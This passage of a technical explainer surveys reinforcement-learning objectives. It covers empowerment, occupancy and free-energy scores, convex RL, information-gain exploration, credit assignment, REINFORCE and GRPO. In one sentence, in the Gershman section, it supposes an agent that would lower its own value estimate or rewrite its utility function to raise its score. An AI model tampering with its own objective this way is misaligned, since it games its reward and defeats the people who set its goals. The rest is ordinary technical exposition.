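Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $S_{t+n}$ is the state it leads to, and $I$ is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. The maximum is over all probability distributions $q$ on action sequences. If the environment is deterministic, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in $n$ steps. For example, a state from which it can reach 20 states scores $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, and a dead end, from which it can reach only one, scores $\ln 1 = 0$.

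The distribution $q$ is used only to calculate how much control is possible, and is not the agent's policy. Empowerment therefore depends on the environment but stays the same when the agent changes its behaviour.

The free energy principle starts from a distribution $q(s)$ over the states an agent should occupy. In the version that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues examine, the agent minimises the expected gap between the distribution of states its actions lead to and $q$. This is the same as giving each step a reward of $\ln q(s') - \ln p(s' \mid s, a)$. The second term is the transition part of the occupancy score, but this reward has no term for the agent's own action probabilities.

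| Score for a step | Depends on the policy? | Depends on the transition probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for staying alive | No | No |
| Empowerment of the next state | No | Yes |
| Free energy reward | No | Yes |
| Occupancy score, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | Yes | No |
| Occupancy score, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1$ | Yes | Yes |

The second column explains most of what Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found when they compared the approaches. Fixed scores give an agent no reason to randomise, except to break ties. The researchers prove that an agent minimising expected free energy in a known environment has a deterministic best policy, and in their simulations it visited only a limited part of the four rooms. If the environment is also deterministic, a discounted version of this agent with no end point behaves exactly like the survival agent.

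The empowerment agent looked five steps ahead and always moved to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment. In a room, it went to the middle, where it could reach the most squares. It left for food when its energy ran low, then returned. When it controlled a cart with a pole balanced on top, it kept the pole nearly upright, because small pushes from there can have many different results. The occupancy agent let the pole swing widely.

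The occupancy agent behaved with the most variety, but its score measures variety. Someone who wants a robot to keep its options open, or a pole to stay upright, might well prefer empowerment. The comparison confirms that the objectives differ, but it doesn't show that any of them is the right account of animal behaviour.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also note that empowerment over several steps isn't the sum of the empowerment of the individual steps, so unlike the occupancy score, it doesn't fit into a Bellman equation. A negative $\beta$ gives an additive approximation of empowerment, because the agent then prefers varied actions with predictable results.

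### A score that includes the agent's own forecast

A score can also change because the agent learns. Information gain, for example, depends on what the agent already believes. Gershman (2025) wants to explain how people invent goals for themselves. In *Subjective functions*, he proposes an objective that depends on how well the agent already predicts its own success. He calls an objective subjective if its definition refers to features of the agent.

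The agent picks a goal state $g$ and gives itself a reward $R_g(s)$ of 1 whenever it is in that state and 0 otherwise. It also has an estimate $\hat V_g(s)$ of the return to expect. The prediction error at each step is

$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat V_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_g(s_t)$$

This is the quantity that temporal difference learning uses to correct the estimate. A positive error means that things are going better than the agent expected. Gershman's agent maximises the discounted sum of these errors instead of the rewards. All the estimates after the first cancel, and the average total is

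$$U_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

The objective is the true value minus the estimated value. If a policy for solving a maze has a true value of 0.7 and the agent estimates it at 0.2, the objective is 0.5. Once the agent has learned the correct value, the objective is 0, even though the maze, the policy and the trajectories haven't changed. Gershman suggests that this is why a solved maze becomes boring, whereas an agent that maximised value would keep solving it.

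If the estimate stays fixed while the agent chooses a policy, subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best for a given goal, so the agent pursues that goal as efficiently as an ordinary agent would. The subtraction matters when the agent chooses between goals. A goal it has mastered might be worth 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, an impossible goal 0 − 0 = 0, and a goal within reach 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so it chooses the goal within reach. As it improves at that goal, the difference shrinks to 0 and it moves on to another.

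In this formula, a forecast is part of the score, whereas usually someone states the score first and the agent then forecasts it. The agent still needs the goal reward $R_g$, because without it $\hat V_g$ would have nothing to estimate.

To choose a goal, the agent must judge where it is underestimating itself, which is difficult in practice because it doesn't know the true value. If it did, it could correct its estimate, and the gap would vanish. Gershman suggests using a substitute, such as the best policy for the agent's present goal, and says that the proposal is not yet a fully worked-out algorithm. The estimate must also stay fixed, because an agent that could set its own estimate would do best by lowering it, just as the chess agent could raise its score by rewriting its utility function.

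Gershman connects the idea to psychology. In an experiment he cites, Chu and Schulz asked young children to get a pencil from a wall. Most of those told just to fetch one took a pencil within easy reach, while those invited to make a game of it tended to jump for a higher one. The result fits the claim that people choose arbitrary goals and then pursue them sensibly, but it isn't specific evidence for prediction error, since children may just enjoy jumping.

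One of his explanations for why people avoid information has a sign error. He writes that the objective is positive when estimates are too optimistic, and that people therefore avoid facts that would correct those estimates. But under his formula, an estimate of 0.8 for something worth 0.5 gives −0.3. His other explanation, that an agent expecting bad surprises should put them off as long as it can, is consistent with the formula.

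### Scoring one run or the average of many

So far, each trajectory has had a score, even if that score depended on the policy or on what the agent had learned. A designer can also score the policy's average behaviour directly, without scoring individual trajectories.

Suppose three agents choose between two rooms at each of ten steps. The first tosses a coin at the start and spends the whole run in the room it picks. Over many runs it spends half its time in each room, so the entropy of its average occupancy is 0.693. But within any run it sees only one room, so the entropy of its occupancy in that run is 0. The second alternates between the rooms, so the entropy is 0.693 both for its average occupancy and for each run. The third tosses a coin at every step.

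| Agent | Entropy of its choices, summed over the run | Entropy of average occupancy | Average entropy of occupancy within a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss, then stays | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Alternates | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Coin toss at every step | 6.931 | 0.693 | 0.640 |

The first column shows the occupancy score of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues without discounting, which favours the agent that keeps tossing coins. Average occupancy is the same for all three agents. Entropy within a run favours the alternating agent, even though it is completely predictable. A designer who asks for "maximum entropy" without specifying which kind could get any of these agents.

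Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, examine what happens when someone optimises the average but cares about single runs. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, averaged over all its runs. If rewards depend only on the state, the ordinary objective is the sum of $r(s)\,d_\pi(s)$ over all states, so doubling a state's share doubles its contribution. Convex reinforcement learning, also known as reinforcement learning with general utilities, allows other functions:

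$$J_\infty(\pi) = F(d_\pi)$$

For exploration, $F$ can be the entropy of $d_\pi$. For imitation, it can measure how far $d_\pi$ is from the share of time an expert spends in each state. Despite the name, $F$ need not be convex. Entropy, for example, is concave.

If we divide such an objective among single steps, each step's score again depends on the policy. The entropy of $d_\pi$ is the average of $-\ln d_\pi(s)$ over the states visited, so a visit to a state scores more if the policy rarely goes there. The agent that tosses one coin scores 0.693 at every step, even though it stays in one room for the whole run, because it spends half of its runs in the other room.

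Mutti and colleagues call $J_\infty$ the infinite-trials objective, since only infinitely many runs are certain to reproduce the average. If an agent will make $n$ runs, the relevant objective is

$$J_n(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[F(d_n)]$$

where $d_n$ is the share of time it actually spends in each state over those runs. In $J_\infty$, one averages the runs and then applies $F$. In $J_n$, one applies $F$ to the actual runs and then averages. With ordinary rewards the order makes no difference, but with entropy it does. For the agent that tosses one coin, $J_n$ is 0 for one run, 0.347 for two, 0.640 for ten, and approaches 0.693 as the number grows. For the alternating agent, it is always 0.693.

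When $n = 1$, the score of a run no longer depends on the policy. $F(d_1)$ is the entropy of the fraction of time one trajectory spends in each state, so it can be computed from that trajectory alone. "Maximise the entropy of the states you visit" is therefore a policy-dependent objective if it refers to average behaviour, and an ordinary trajectory score if it refers to each run.

### How much can the wrong average cost?

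Mutti and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss from using the policy that is best for $J_\infty$ when $J_n$ is what matters. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the loss is no more than

$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(4T/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $T$ is the length of a run, $S$ is the number of states, and $L$ limits how sharply $F$ can change. To halve the limit, one needs four times as many runs.

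The formula shows how the limit shrinks, but the limit is too loose to be informative for small problems. With three states, six steps, $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it allows a loss of 146 for a single run, although two values of such an $F$ can differ by at most 2. The limit falls below 2 only after more than 5,300 runs. Strictly speaking, the formula doesn't cover entropy, because entropy's slope grows without bound as a state's share approaches zero.

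The experiments are better evidence that the loss is real. Mutti and colleagues built three problems small enough to solve exactly, found the best policy for one run and the best policy for the average, and tested both on 1,000 single runs. The exploration problem had three states and six steps. The best policy for one run took no random actions and visited each state twice in every run, for an entropy of $\ln 3 = 1.099$. The best policy for the average randomised in all three states, so some runs visited the states unevenly. A run that visits them three, two and one times has an entropy of 1.011.

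In the imitation problem, an expert spent a third of its time in one state and two thirds in another. Over 12 steps, the best policy for one run always matched these shares, while the other policy sometimes missed them. The third problem was an investment choice between safe and risky assets over five steps, scored on the worst 40% of outcomes. The best policy for one run adjusted its choices to how earlier investments had turned out and did significantly better.

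Mutti and colleagues designed these problems to be as simple as possible, so the problems show that the loss can occur, but not how often. The objective should depend on how the policy will be used. A team that will pool data from thousands of runs can reasonably optimise the average. A car that drives one passenger home, or a trading strategy that will be used once, should do well in that single run.

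Optimising for single runs is harder because the agent has to remember the run so far. In all three problems, the best policy for the average depended only on the current state. To find the best policy for one run, Mutti and colleagues expanded the state to include the trajectory so far and gave the entire score as a reward at the end. The number of these expanded states grows exponentially with the length of the run.

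But the agent needs to track only its current state and the number of visits to each state, because $F$ ignores their order. After 100 steps, there are 5,151 ways to divide the visits among three states. With many states, the number of possible combinations of counts also becomes huge, so tracking counts helps most in small problems.

### Which objectives can express which?

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 kinds of objective, and their results also show that it matters whether a function is applied before or after averaging. They count one kind as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs, considering only policies that depend on the current state alone.

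Applying an arbitrary function to each trajectory's return and then averaging is exactly as expressive as averaging any fixed trajectory score. The proof uses rewards that give every trajectory a different return. The return then identifies the trajectory, so the function can assign it any score the designer likes.

Applying a function after averaging can express goals that no fixed trajectory score can. For example, a courier must deliver a parcel with probability at least 0.5, and anything above that is equally good. Success rates of 0.6 and 0.9 should tie, and 0.4 should rank lower. Suppose a success scores $u$ and a failure scores $v$. For 0.6 and 0.9 to have the same average score, $u$ must equal $v$, but then 0.4 ties with them too. We can express the goal by scoring successes 1 and failures 0, averaging those scores, and then assigning 1 to averages of at least 0.5 and 0 to the rest.

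Three levels of objective emerge for these policies. Each can express everything that the levels above it in the table can:

| What receives the number | A goal that the level above can't express |
|---|---|
| Each trajectory, followed by averaging | |
| The whole trajectory distribution | Deliver with probability at least 0.5 |
| The policy itself | Choose to brake in a state the agent never reaches |

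The middle level contains convex reinforcement learning. Subramani and colleagues prove that any function of the trajectory distribution can also be written as a function of how often, with discounting, the policy makes each transition from one state to another by a given action. This is consistent with the two-room example, where average occupancy couldn't separate the agents, because Mutti and colleagues count states, while Subramani and colleagues count transitions. An agent that stays put and one that alternates spend equal time in each room on average, but only the second moves between them.

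Another equivalent description uses several ordinary reward functions and lets the designer combine their average returns in any way. This is impractical because it may need too many reward functions. The grid of four rooms, with 104 squares and nine actions, could need 104 × 9 × 104 = 97,344, even without counting the agent's energy.

Some goals can't be expressed even by giving every policy its own score. Suppose a designer wants the safest policy and uses speed only to break exact ties. Real-number scores can't always represent this ranking, because each level of safety needs its own range of scores to separate the speeds, and there can be too many levels to fit all those ranges into the real numbers. In those cases, the designer can still state the goal as a ranking, but not as a single quantity to maximise.

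The occupancy score with $\beta = 0$ is a case of what Subramani and colleagues call regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a function of the policy's action probabilities to the reward at each step. They show that regularised reinforcement learning and reward machines can each express some rankings that the other can't. The same is true when either is compared with any of three other kinds of objective: long-run average reward, a function of the average return, and temporal logic, in which a run either satisfies a statement such as "never press the button" or doesn't.

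Long-run average reward ignores anything that affects only the beginning of a run. Temporal logic gives every run 1 or 0, so it can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. With a reward machine, a small enough change in the policy always makes only a small change in its value, so reward machines can't express objectives where the value jumps suddenly. "Never press the button" is one such objective. In a run that never ends, an agent that presses the button with probability 0.0001 at each step is certain to press it eventually, so its value is 0, while an agent that never presses it has a value of 1.

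The comparison leaves out how hard each objective is to optimise, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general. Their equivalence results also rely on arbitrary functions that could change abruptly between almost identical returns. Such a function can specify a goal exactly but give a learning algorithm almost no indication of how to improve.

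## Do information-based scores make an agent explore well?

A designer who has no task for an agent can score each trajectory by how much the agent learned from it. This score should make the agent explore, and what the agent learns may help with many later tasks. The score is therefore a good test of what scoring trajectories can achieve without a task reward.

Let a world $w$ be one complete rule for how the environment responds to actions. The agent doesn't know which world it is in. It starts with a probability $P(w)$ for each world, the prior, and a trajectory changes these probabilities to $P(w \mid \tau)$, the posterior. The information gain of the trajectory is the divergence of the later beliefs from the earlier ones:

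$$U(\tau) = \sum_w P(w \mid \tau)\,\log_2 \frac{P(w \mid \tau)}{P(w)}$$

The gain is measured in bits. If eight worlds are equally likely at first and the trajectory rules out all but one, the gain is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If no belief changes, the gain is 0.

With a fixed prior, this score depends on the trajectory but not on the policy that produced it. Bayes' rule multiplies each world's prior by the probability of the trajectory in that world. This probability has one factor from the policy and one from the world for every step. The policy's factors are the same in every world, because the agent can't base its actions on something it doesn't know, so they cancel:

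$$P(w \mid \tau) = \frac{P(w)\prod_t p_w(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)}{\sum_{w'} P(w')\prod_t p_{w'}(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)}$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation that follows action $a_t$, and $h_t$ is everything before that action. An agent that opens a box by chance learns exactly as much as one that always opens it.

If the beliefs are stored in a neural network that keeps learning, the prior changes during training. Once the network has learned from a trajectory, an identical trajectory scores lower. Earlier policies affect the score indirectly, because they determined which data the network has seen. But for a given state of the network, the score is still a fixed function of the trajectory.

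### Two looks at a hidden coin

A coin under a cup is equally likely to be heads or tails. An agent that looks under the cup gains 1 bit of information. If it looks again, it learns nothing new, so the whole trajectory is worth 1 bit. But if the designer scores each look separately against the starting beliefs, each counts as a change from 50% to 100%, and the two looks total 2 bits. A hundred looks would count as 100 bits, so the agent would have no reason to look under another cup.

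The chain rule of information theory repairs this by comparing each observation with the beliefs just before it:

$$I(w;\tau) = \sum_t I(w; o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The left side is the average information gain of a whole trajectory, and each term on the right is the average gain from one step, given everything before it. The first look contributes 1 bit and the second contributes 0. As with the courier's parcels, the reward for a step depends on the past, but a state that includes the agent's current beliefs is enough to compute that reward.

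The rule holds on average, but not in every run. Suppose the agent sees the coin only in two blurry photographs, each of which shows the correct side with probability 0.8. If the photographs disagree, the agent's beliefs change twice and end up where they started.

| Photographs | Probability | Gain of the whole run | Sum of the two step gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.68 | 0.677 | 0.395 |
| Disagree | 0.32 | 0 | 0.600 |
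| **Average** | | **0.461** | **0.461** |

The two columns rank single runs in opposite orders, but they give every policy the same average, so they rank policies identically. To make the step rewards match in every run, a designer can use the change in $U$ at each step, which may be negative. With these rewards, the steps score +0.278 and −0.278 when the photographs disagree.

Some other measures of belief change lack this property. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example with four unknown bits, and so sixteen equally likely worlds. One action reveals all four bits at once. Another reveals only three, one after the other. Information gain is 4 bits for the first action and 3 for the second. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in all sixteen probabilities, the first action earns 1.875, while the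 second earns 1 for each bit, or 3 in total. An agent with this reward chooses the second action and learns less, because its beliefs change more times along the way. If the changes are squared before they are added, the agent prefers to learn all four bits.

### A coin that the agent can toss for ever

Laurent Orseau proposed two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent, which Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, call entropy-seeking and information-seeking. The entropy-seeking agent prefers observations that it finds hard to predict. The information-seeking agent prefers observations that it expects to change its beliefs about the world. For a single observation $o$, the two quantities are related by

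$$I(w;o) = H(o) - H(o \mid w)$$

where $H(o)$ is how unpredictable the observation is to the agent, and $H(o \mid w)$ is how unpredictable it would still be if the agent knew the world. The second term measures pure noise. If every possible world is deterministic, it is zero, and both agents want the same thing. For the hidden coin, for example, both assign 1 bit to the first look and 0 to the second.

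Suppose the agent can toss a coin as often as it likes and knows that the coin is fair. The entropy-seeking agent gets 1 bit from each toss, so a thousand tosses give it 1,000 bits, while the information-seeking agent gets nothing. If the coin's bias is unknown and all biases are equally likely at first, the information-seeking agent gets about 0.28 bits from the first toss, but only about 0.007 from the hundredth. It therefore stops tossing once another action offers more information.

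Leike and Hutter credit Orseau's papers with proofs that the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents both eventually learn their environment perfectly. This can't be true of the entropy-seeking agent in every environment with a permanent source of noise. Suppose each observation has only two possible values, and the agent can either toss a fair coin or try a door. Nothing is less predictable than the toss, so the agent can keep tossing forever without losing any score and never try the door. Viteri and colleagues cite a more specific theorem about the information-seeking agent, which Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter published in 2013. Under certain assumptions about the prior and the horizon, and if a best policy exists, the agent comes to predict correctly what would happen from its present situation, even under policies it doesn't follow.

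Simulations agree with this analysis. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) tested such agents in small grid worlds. The entropy-seeking agents stayed by a source of noise instead of exploring, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. In a ten-by-ten maze, it visited every reachable square well before step 200.

Seeking information can also help an agent that has a task. AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser, explores too little to overcome a misleading prior. Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds a knowledge-seeking component to AIXI. Leike and Hutter report that the gap between BayesExp's value and the best possible value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero in every environment in a very broad class.

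How well information gain protects against noise depends on what the information is about. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the term can refer to information about the rule that governs the environment or about its current hidden state. Every throw of a fair die reveals a new hidden state and so yields $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ nats (2.58 bits), however often the agent has thrown the die before. An agent scored on information about the hidden state would therefore favor the die as much as an entropy-seeking agent would.

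### Conditional information gain

A large neural network doesn't provide exact probabilities for every possible world, so its information gain is too hard to compute. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a substitute called conditional information gain. The agent trains five networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. All five learn from the same past data but start from different random weights. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce, so the agent uses their disagreement to estimate what it doesn't know.

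The agent plans by imagining runs of 15 steps. Plan2Explore, an older method, adds up the networks' disagreement at each step, so it counts the hidden coin twice. Joseph and colleagues also compare the patterns of disagreement at different steps. An entry $K_{jt}$ of a matrix $K$ is large if the networks disagree in the same way at steps $j$ and $t$. Adding the estimated noise $\nu$ to each diagonal entry gives a matrix $\tilde K$, and the score of the imagined run is $\log \det \tilde K$. This score splits exactly into step rewards:

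$$r_t = \log\left(K_{tt} + \nu - k_t^\top \tilde K_{<t}^{-1} k_t\right)$$

The vector $k_t$ contains the similarities between step $t$ and the earlier steps, and $\tilde K_{<t}$ is the part of the matrix for those earlier steps. The subtracted term is the part of the disagreement that the earlier steps already cover.

Suppose an imagined run has two steps, each with a disagreement of 4, and the noise is 1. If the two disagreements are unrelated, each step scores $\ln 5 = 1.61$, for a total of 3.22. If they are identical, the first step scores 1.61 and the second scores $\ln(5 - 16/5) = 0.59$, for a total of 2.20. The second step still adds something because one noisy observation doesn't remove all the uncertainty. Plan2Explore would give 8 in both cases. The order of the steps affects how the total is divided between them but not the total, so the total is a score for the set of things the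 run would probe.

The score approximates all possible worlds with five networks and the true distributions with bell curves. Identifying the right network yields at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, and a single observation with many components could reach that limit. Joseph and colleagues avoid this by reducing the comparison of any two steps to one number, but the result is no longer a strict upper bound on the information gain.

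The method ran on twelve tasks without any task reward. Three were mazes with doors, keys or boxes, four were simulated robot tasks, and five were noisy versions of these. In the noisy versions, one of the agent's actions changed some colours at random, which gave it an endless source of randomness. Six other methods used the same world model: Plan2Explore, two methods that reward prediction errors (ICM and RND), one that rewards rarely visited states (APT), one that discourages repetition within a run (E3B), and the product of E3B and Plan2Explore. Each method ran five times per task.

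In a maze of seven connected rooms, the new method reached the goal about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. In all three noisy mazes, it stayed ahead of Plan2Explore, while the other methods' success rates fell to almost zero. It also led by a wide margin in two robot tasks where successive steps tend to probe the same thing. For each of the six rival methods, the estimated probability that the new method beats it on a randomly chosen task was above 0.79.

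Other methods did better than the new one on some tasks. In the hardest maze without noise, APT succeeded about twice as often, which contradicts the paper's statement that only the new method reached the top tier on every task. In a robot task with few possibilities to discover, Plan2Explore and RND did best. In a noisy button puzzle, the product of E3B and Plan2Explore did best, and Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for that.

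The evidence that the chain rule itself helps is narrower. Besides subtracting a term, the new method differs from Plan2Explore by taking a logarithm and including the noise. Joseph and colleagues removed components one at a time in only one task, in which a four-legged robot explores a maze. The robot still explored without the subtracted term but took longer, and it stopped exploring early without the reduction to one number per pair of steps.

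*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from comparing 24 intrinsic objectives by how well the resulting world models supported later tasks. Across nine settings, the mean gain was 10.7% for conditional information gain and 19.8% for plain disagreement. Two methods that reward novelty did better still. Proto-RL, which rewards rarely visited states, had a mean gain of 25.8%, and Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within a run by novelty over the agent's lifetime, had 23.8%. These results are compatible with those of Joseph and colleagues, who used an older world model and measured how much the agent visited or achieved while exploring. But they suggest that exploring more widely isn't always the best preparation for a task.

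### What could the agent have learned by acting differently?

Counting visited places or solved mazes is a rough way to judge exploration. Viteri and colleagues propose a formal criterion based on counterfactual information, which is information about what would have happened under other policies. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone who has A's record, but doesn't know which world is the true one, could imitate the records B would have collected from the start. The imitator may use randomness and a different procedure for each target. The imitation's error must shrink towards zero as A's record grows, and for each required accuracy, the same length of record must be enough in every possible world.

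The main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once, after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action commits it permanently to one of two modes, inspecting or playing. If it inspects, a display shows whether the alarm will ever ring, then goes dark. If it plays, the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and random colours, according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

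Inspecting is better exploration than playing. Someone with the inspector's record can reproduce the player's by generating the display's output from the known rule and copying the alarm signals. But someone with the player's record can't reproduce the inspector's answer about the alarm, because after any period of silence the alarm might still ring later or never ring. They can only guess, with error 1/2. If a policy inspects with probability $s$, the error is $(1-s)/2$.

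| Score | Policies with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Count-based bonus for rare observations, over 64 or more steps | Those that play |
| Surprise at each observation, discounted | Those that play |
| Empowerment, discounted or averaged over time | Those that play |
| Information gain, discounted or over a finite run | Those that inspect |
| Information gain, undiscounted over an endless run | All policies tie |

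The first three scores reward the display for being varied, unpredictable or controllable, although the agent has nothing to learn from it. Information gain fails only in the last row, and even there it doesn't score playing higher than not playing.

The tie arises because the player's average information gain catches up with the inspector's. Viteri and colleagues assign probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. The agent's initial uncertainty is then 2 bits. After ten opportunities, the inspector has gained 1.999 bits on average and the player 1.993, and both totals approach 2. But the criterion depends on the worst world, and however long the player waits, there is a world in which the alarm rings later.

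Whether this counts as a failure depends on how much the worst case matters. After ten opportunities without a ring, the player gives a future ring a probability of about 1 in 1,000. That is close enough to certainty for most purposes, but not for a designer who must guarantee something about every possible machine.

Viteri and colleagues prove that total undiscounted information gain has no such ties when the sets of worlds, actions and observations are finite and the prior gives every world a positive probability. Any strict improvement in exploration then increases the score, because a small average error rules out a large error in any single world. For example, if the least likely world has probability 0.1, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.01 in any world.

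The result extends to some infinite sets of worlds. The worlds must have positive probabilities, the initial uncertainty must be finite, and the set must be compact. Compactness here means that if a sequence of worlds in the set approaches some pattern of behaviour, a world in the set has that behaviour. The alarm example violates this condition. As the ring moves later and later, the worlds approach one in which the display indicates that the alarm will ring but it never does, and no such world is in the set.

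The guarantee doesn't cover discounted information gain. Discounting favours inspection on the alarm machine, but elsewhere it can favour learning less sooner over learning more later. Suppose an agent can learn three of four bits now or all four bits five steps later, but not both. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option is worth 3 and the second is worth 4 × 0.9⁵ = 2.36, so the agent chooses the first and learns one bit less.

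Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that increases with every strict improvement, whatever the set of worlds. The score is 1 minus a weighted sum of errors, one for each experiment on a list of those the agent could have done. Each error measures how badly the agent's record reproduces that experiment. No algorithm can compute this score in general. On 22 small test problems that involved reproducing slightly longer experiments, a simplified version beat a standard measure of belief change on 18, tied on two and lost on two. An earlier benchmark had shown no wins over the same measure, and Viteri and colleagues do not claim a broad practical advantage.

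Even a perfect score can't always produce complete exploration. If the agent may read only one of two hidden bits, a policy that reads the first with probability $s$ has an error of $(1-s)/2$ for the first bit and $s/2$ for the second. Reducing one error increases the other, so the designer decides which bit matters more by weighting the errors.

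## How can an agent learn from one score per trajectory?

An agent trying to find a policy that scores well may get its score only at the end of a run. It then has one number for perhaps hundreds of actions, some of which helped and some of which did harm. Working out how much each action contributed is called the credit assignment problem. In *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, Schubert (2022) calls the usual solution, discounting by time, rudimentary. An action gets less credit the earlier it happened, even if it decided the outcome.

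### Learning from the score alone

The simplest method makes no attempt to divide the credit. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. To improve the policy, the agent needs the gradient of its objective $J$, which is the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises the average score fastest. The score $U(\tau)$ of each trajectory is fixed, so only the probabilities change:

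$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau U(\tau)\,\nabla p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid \theta)\,U(\tau)\,\nabla \log p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. It turns the gradient into an average over trajectories, which the agent can estimate by running its policy. The probability of a trajectory is a product, so its logarithm is a sum of terms for the starting state, the transitions and the policy's choices. Only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$, which leaves

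$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[U(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

An agent can learn from one score per trajectory using REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. After each trajectory, the agent adjusts the probability of every action it took in proportion to the trajectory's score. It doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, and the method works even if the score can't be split into step rewards.

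If the score depends on the policy, the derivation gains a second term, the average of $\nabla U_\theta(\tau)$. This term is zero for the occupancy score, which rewards unlikely actions, because the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ is always zero. Treating the current scores as fixed was therefore nearly correct for small changes in the policy.

### The cost in variance

REINFORCE's gradient estimate is correct on average, but the estimate from a single run can be very inaccurate. Suppose an agent picks A or B 100 times, and its score is the number of As. Each pick has its own parameter $\theta_t$, with the probability of A equal to $1/(1+e^{-\theta_t})$, and every probability starts at 0.5. The gradient of $\log \pi$ with respect to $\theta_t$ is then +0.5 if the agent picks A and −0.5 if it picks B. The true gradient of the average score for the first pick is 0.25.

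A run that starts with A and scores 53 gives an estimate of 26.5, while one that starts with B and scores 52 gives −26. The other 99 picks don't depend on the first, but the total includes their points, so the typical error is about 100 times the quantity the agent is estimating.

Subtracting a fixed number, called a baseline, from the score removes most of this error. It doesn't change the average estimate, because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so the baseline's effects on them cancel. With a baseline of 50, the two estimates above become 1.5 and −1.

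The agent can then replace the score with $Q^U_\pi(h_t, a_t)$, the average score of all runs that share the same path so far and the same next action. This also leaves the average gradient unchanged, and it removes the noise from later picks. On the first pick, A has a value of 50.5 and B has a value of 49.5, so their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and every run gives a gradient of exactly 0.25 for that pick.

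| Number that multiplies the gradient of $\log \pi$ | Typical error of one run's estimate | Runs needed to bring the error down to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 25.1 | 10,100 |
| Score minus 50 | 2.5 | 99 |
| Exact advantage | 0 | 1 |

An agent doesn't know the exact advantage, so it usually trains a second network to estimate values. The literature calls this network the critic and the policy the actor. (This is the "adaptive critic" that learns to predict the return, and not the part of the environment that issues the reward.)

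*Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) argues that even plain REINFORCE relies on values. Some researchers prefer policy-gradient models of animal behaviour because they don't seem to require the brain to represent values. Fox and Loewenstein reply that such a model needs values to learn, though not to act, because the observed return is an estimate of $Q$ from a single run. The agent can use the immediate reward instead only in problems where each run has one choice.

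They also note that the method still works when an agent can judge a whole trajectory but not its individual steps. The score $U(\tau)$ is then exact for the run that happened, but when used to estimate $Q$, it is a very noisy forecast of what the same action would lead to next time.

### Why the critic goes out of date

In the earlier choice between left and right, a critic trained while the agent picks the good branch with probability 0.2 will value left at 2 and right at 4, so it pushes the agent to the right. If the agent then learns to pick the good branch with probability 0.9, left is worth 9, but the old critic still pushes the agent to the right.

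An outdated critic does less harm as a baseline for observed scores than as a substitute for them. Any baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, so a bad one slows learning without biasing it. This is a good reason to use the critic's estimate only as a baseline, although the gradient is then noisier than if the estimate replaced the scores.

Schubert tested hindsight credit assignment, which estimates how likely an action was, given what happened later in the run. The agent can then assign credit to every action it could have taken, not just the one it took. But these probabilities depend on the policy, and the estimates lagged behind as the policy improved. When Schubert supplied the exact probabilities, the method could beat the ordinary one on every task, so the problem was in the estimates rather than the idea. Extra training on runs from a different policy sometimes made the estimator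 worse. The tasks were small, so the experiments don't show how serious the problem is for large networks.

### Comparing several answers to one question

For a large language model, the critic is expensive. It is typically as large as the model it helps to train, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method that does without it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score $r_i$, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The advantage of answer $i$ is

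$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers and std is their standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +2.65. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, the group contains no information about which answers to prefer.

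The rest of the objective keeps updates small. It stops rewarding a change once an answer's probability has moved too far from its value when the answer was generated, and it penalises distance from a reference model.

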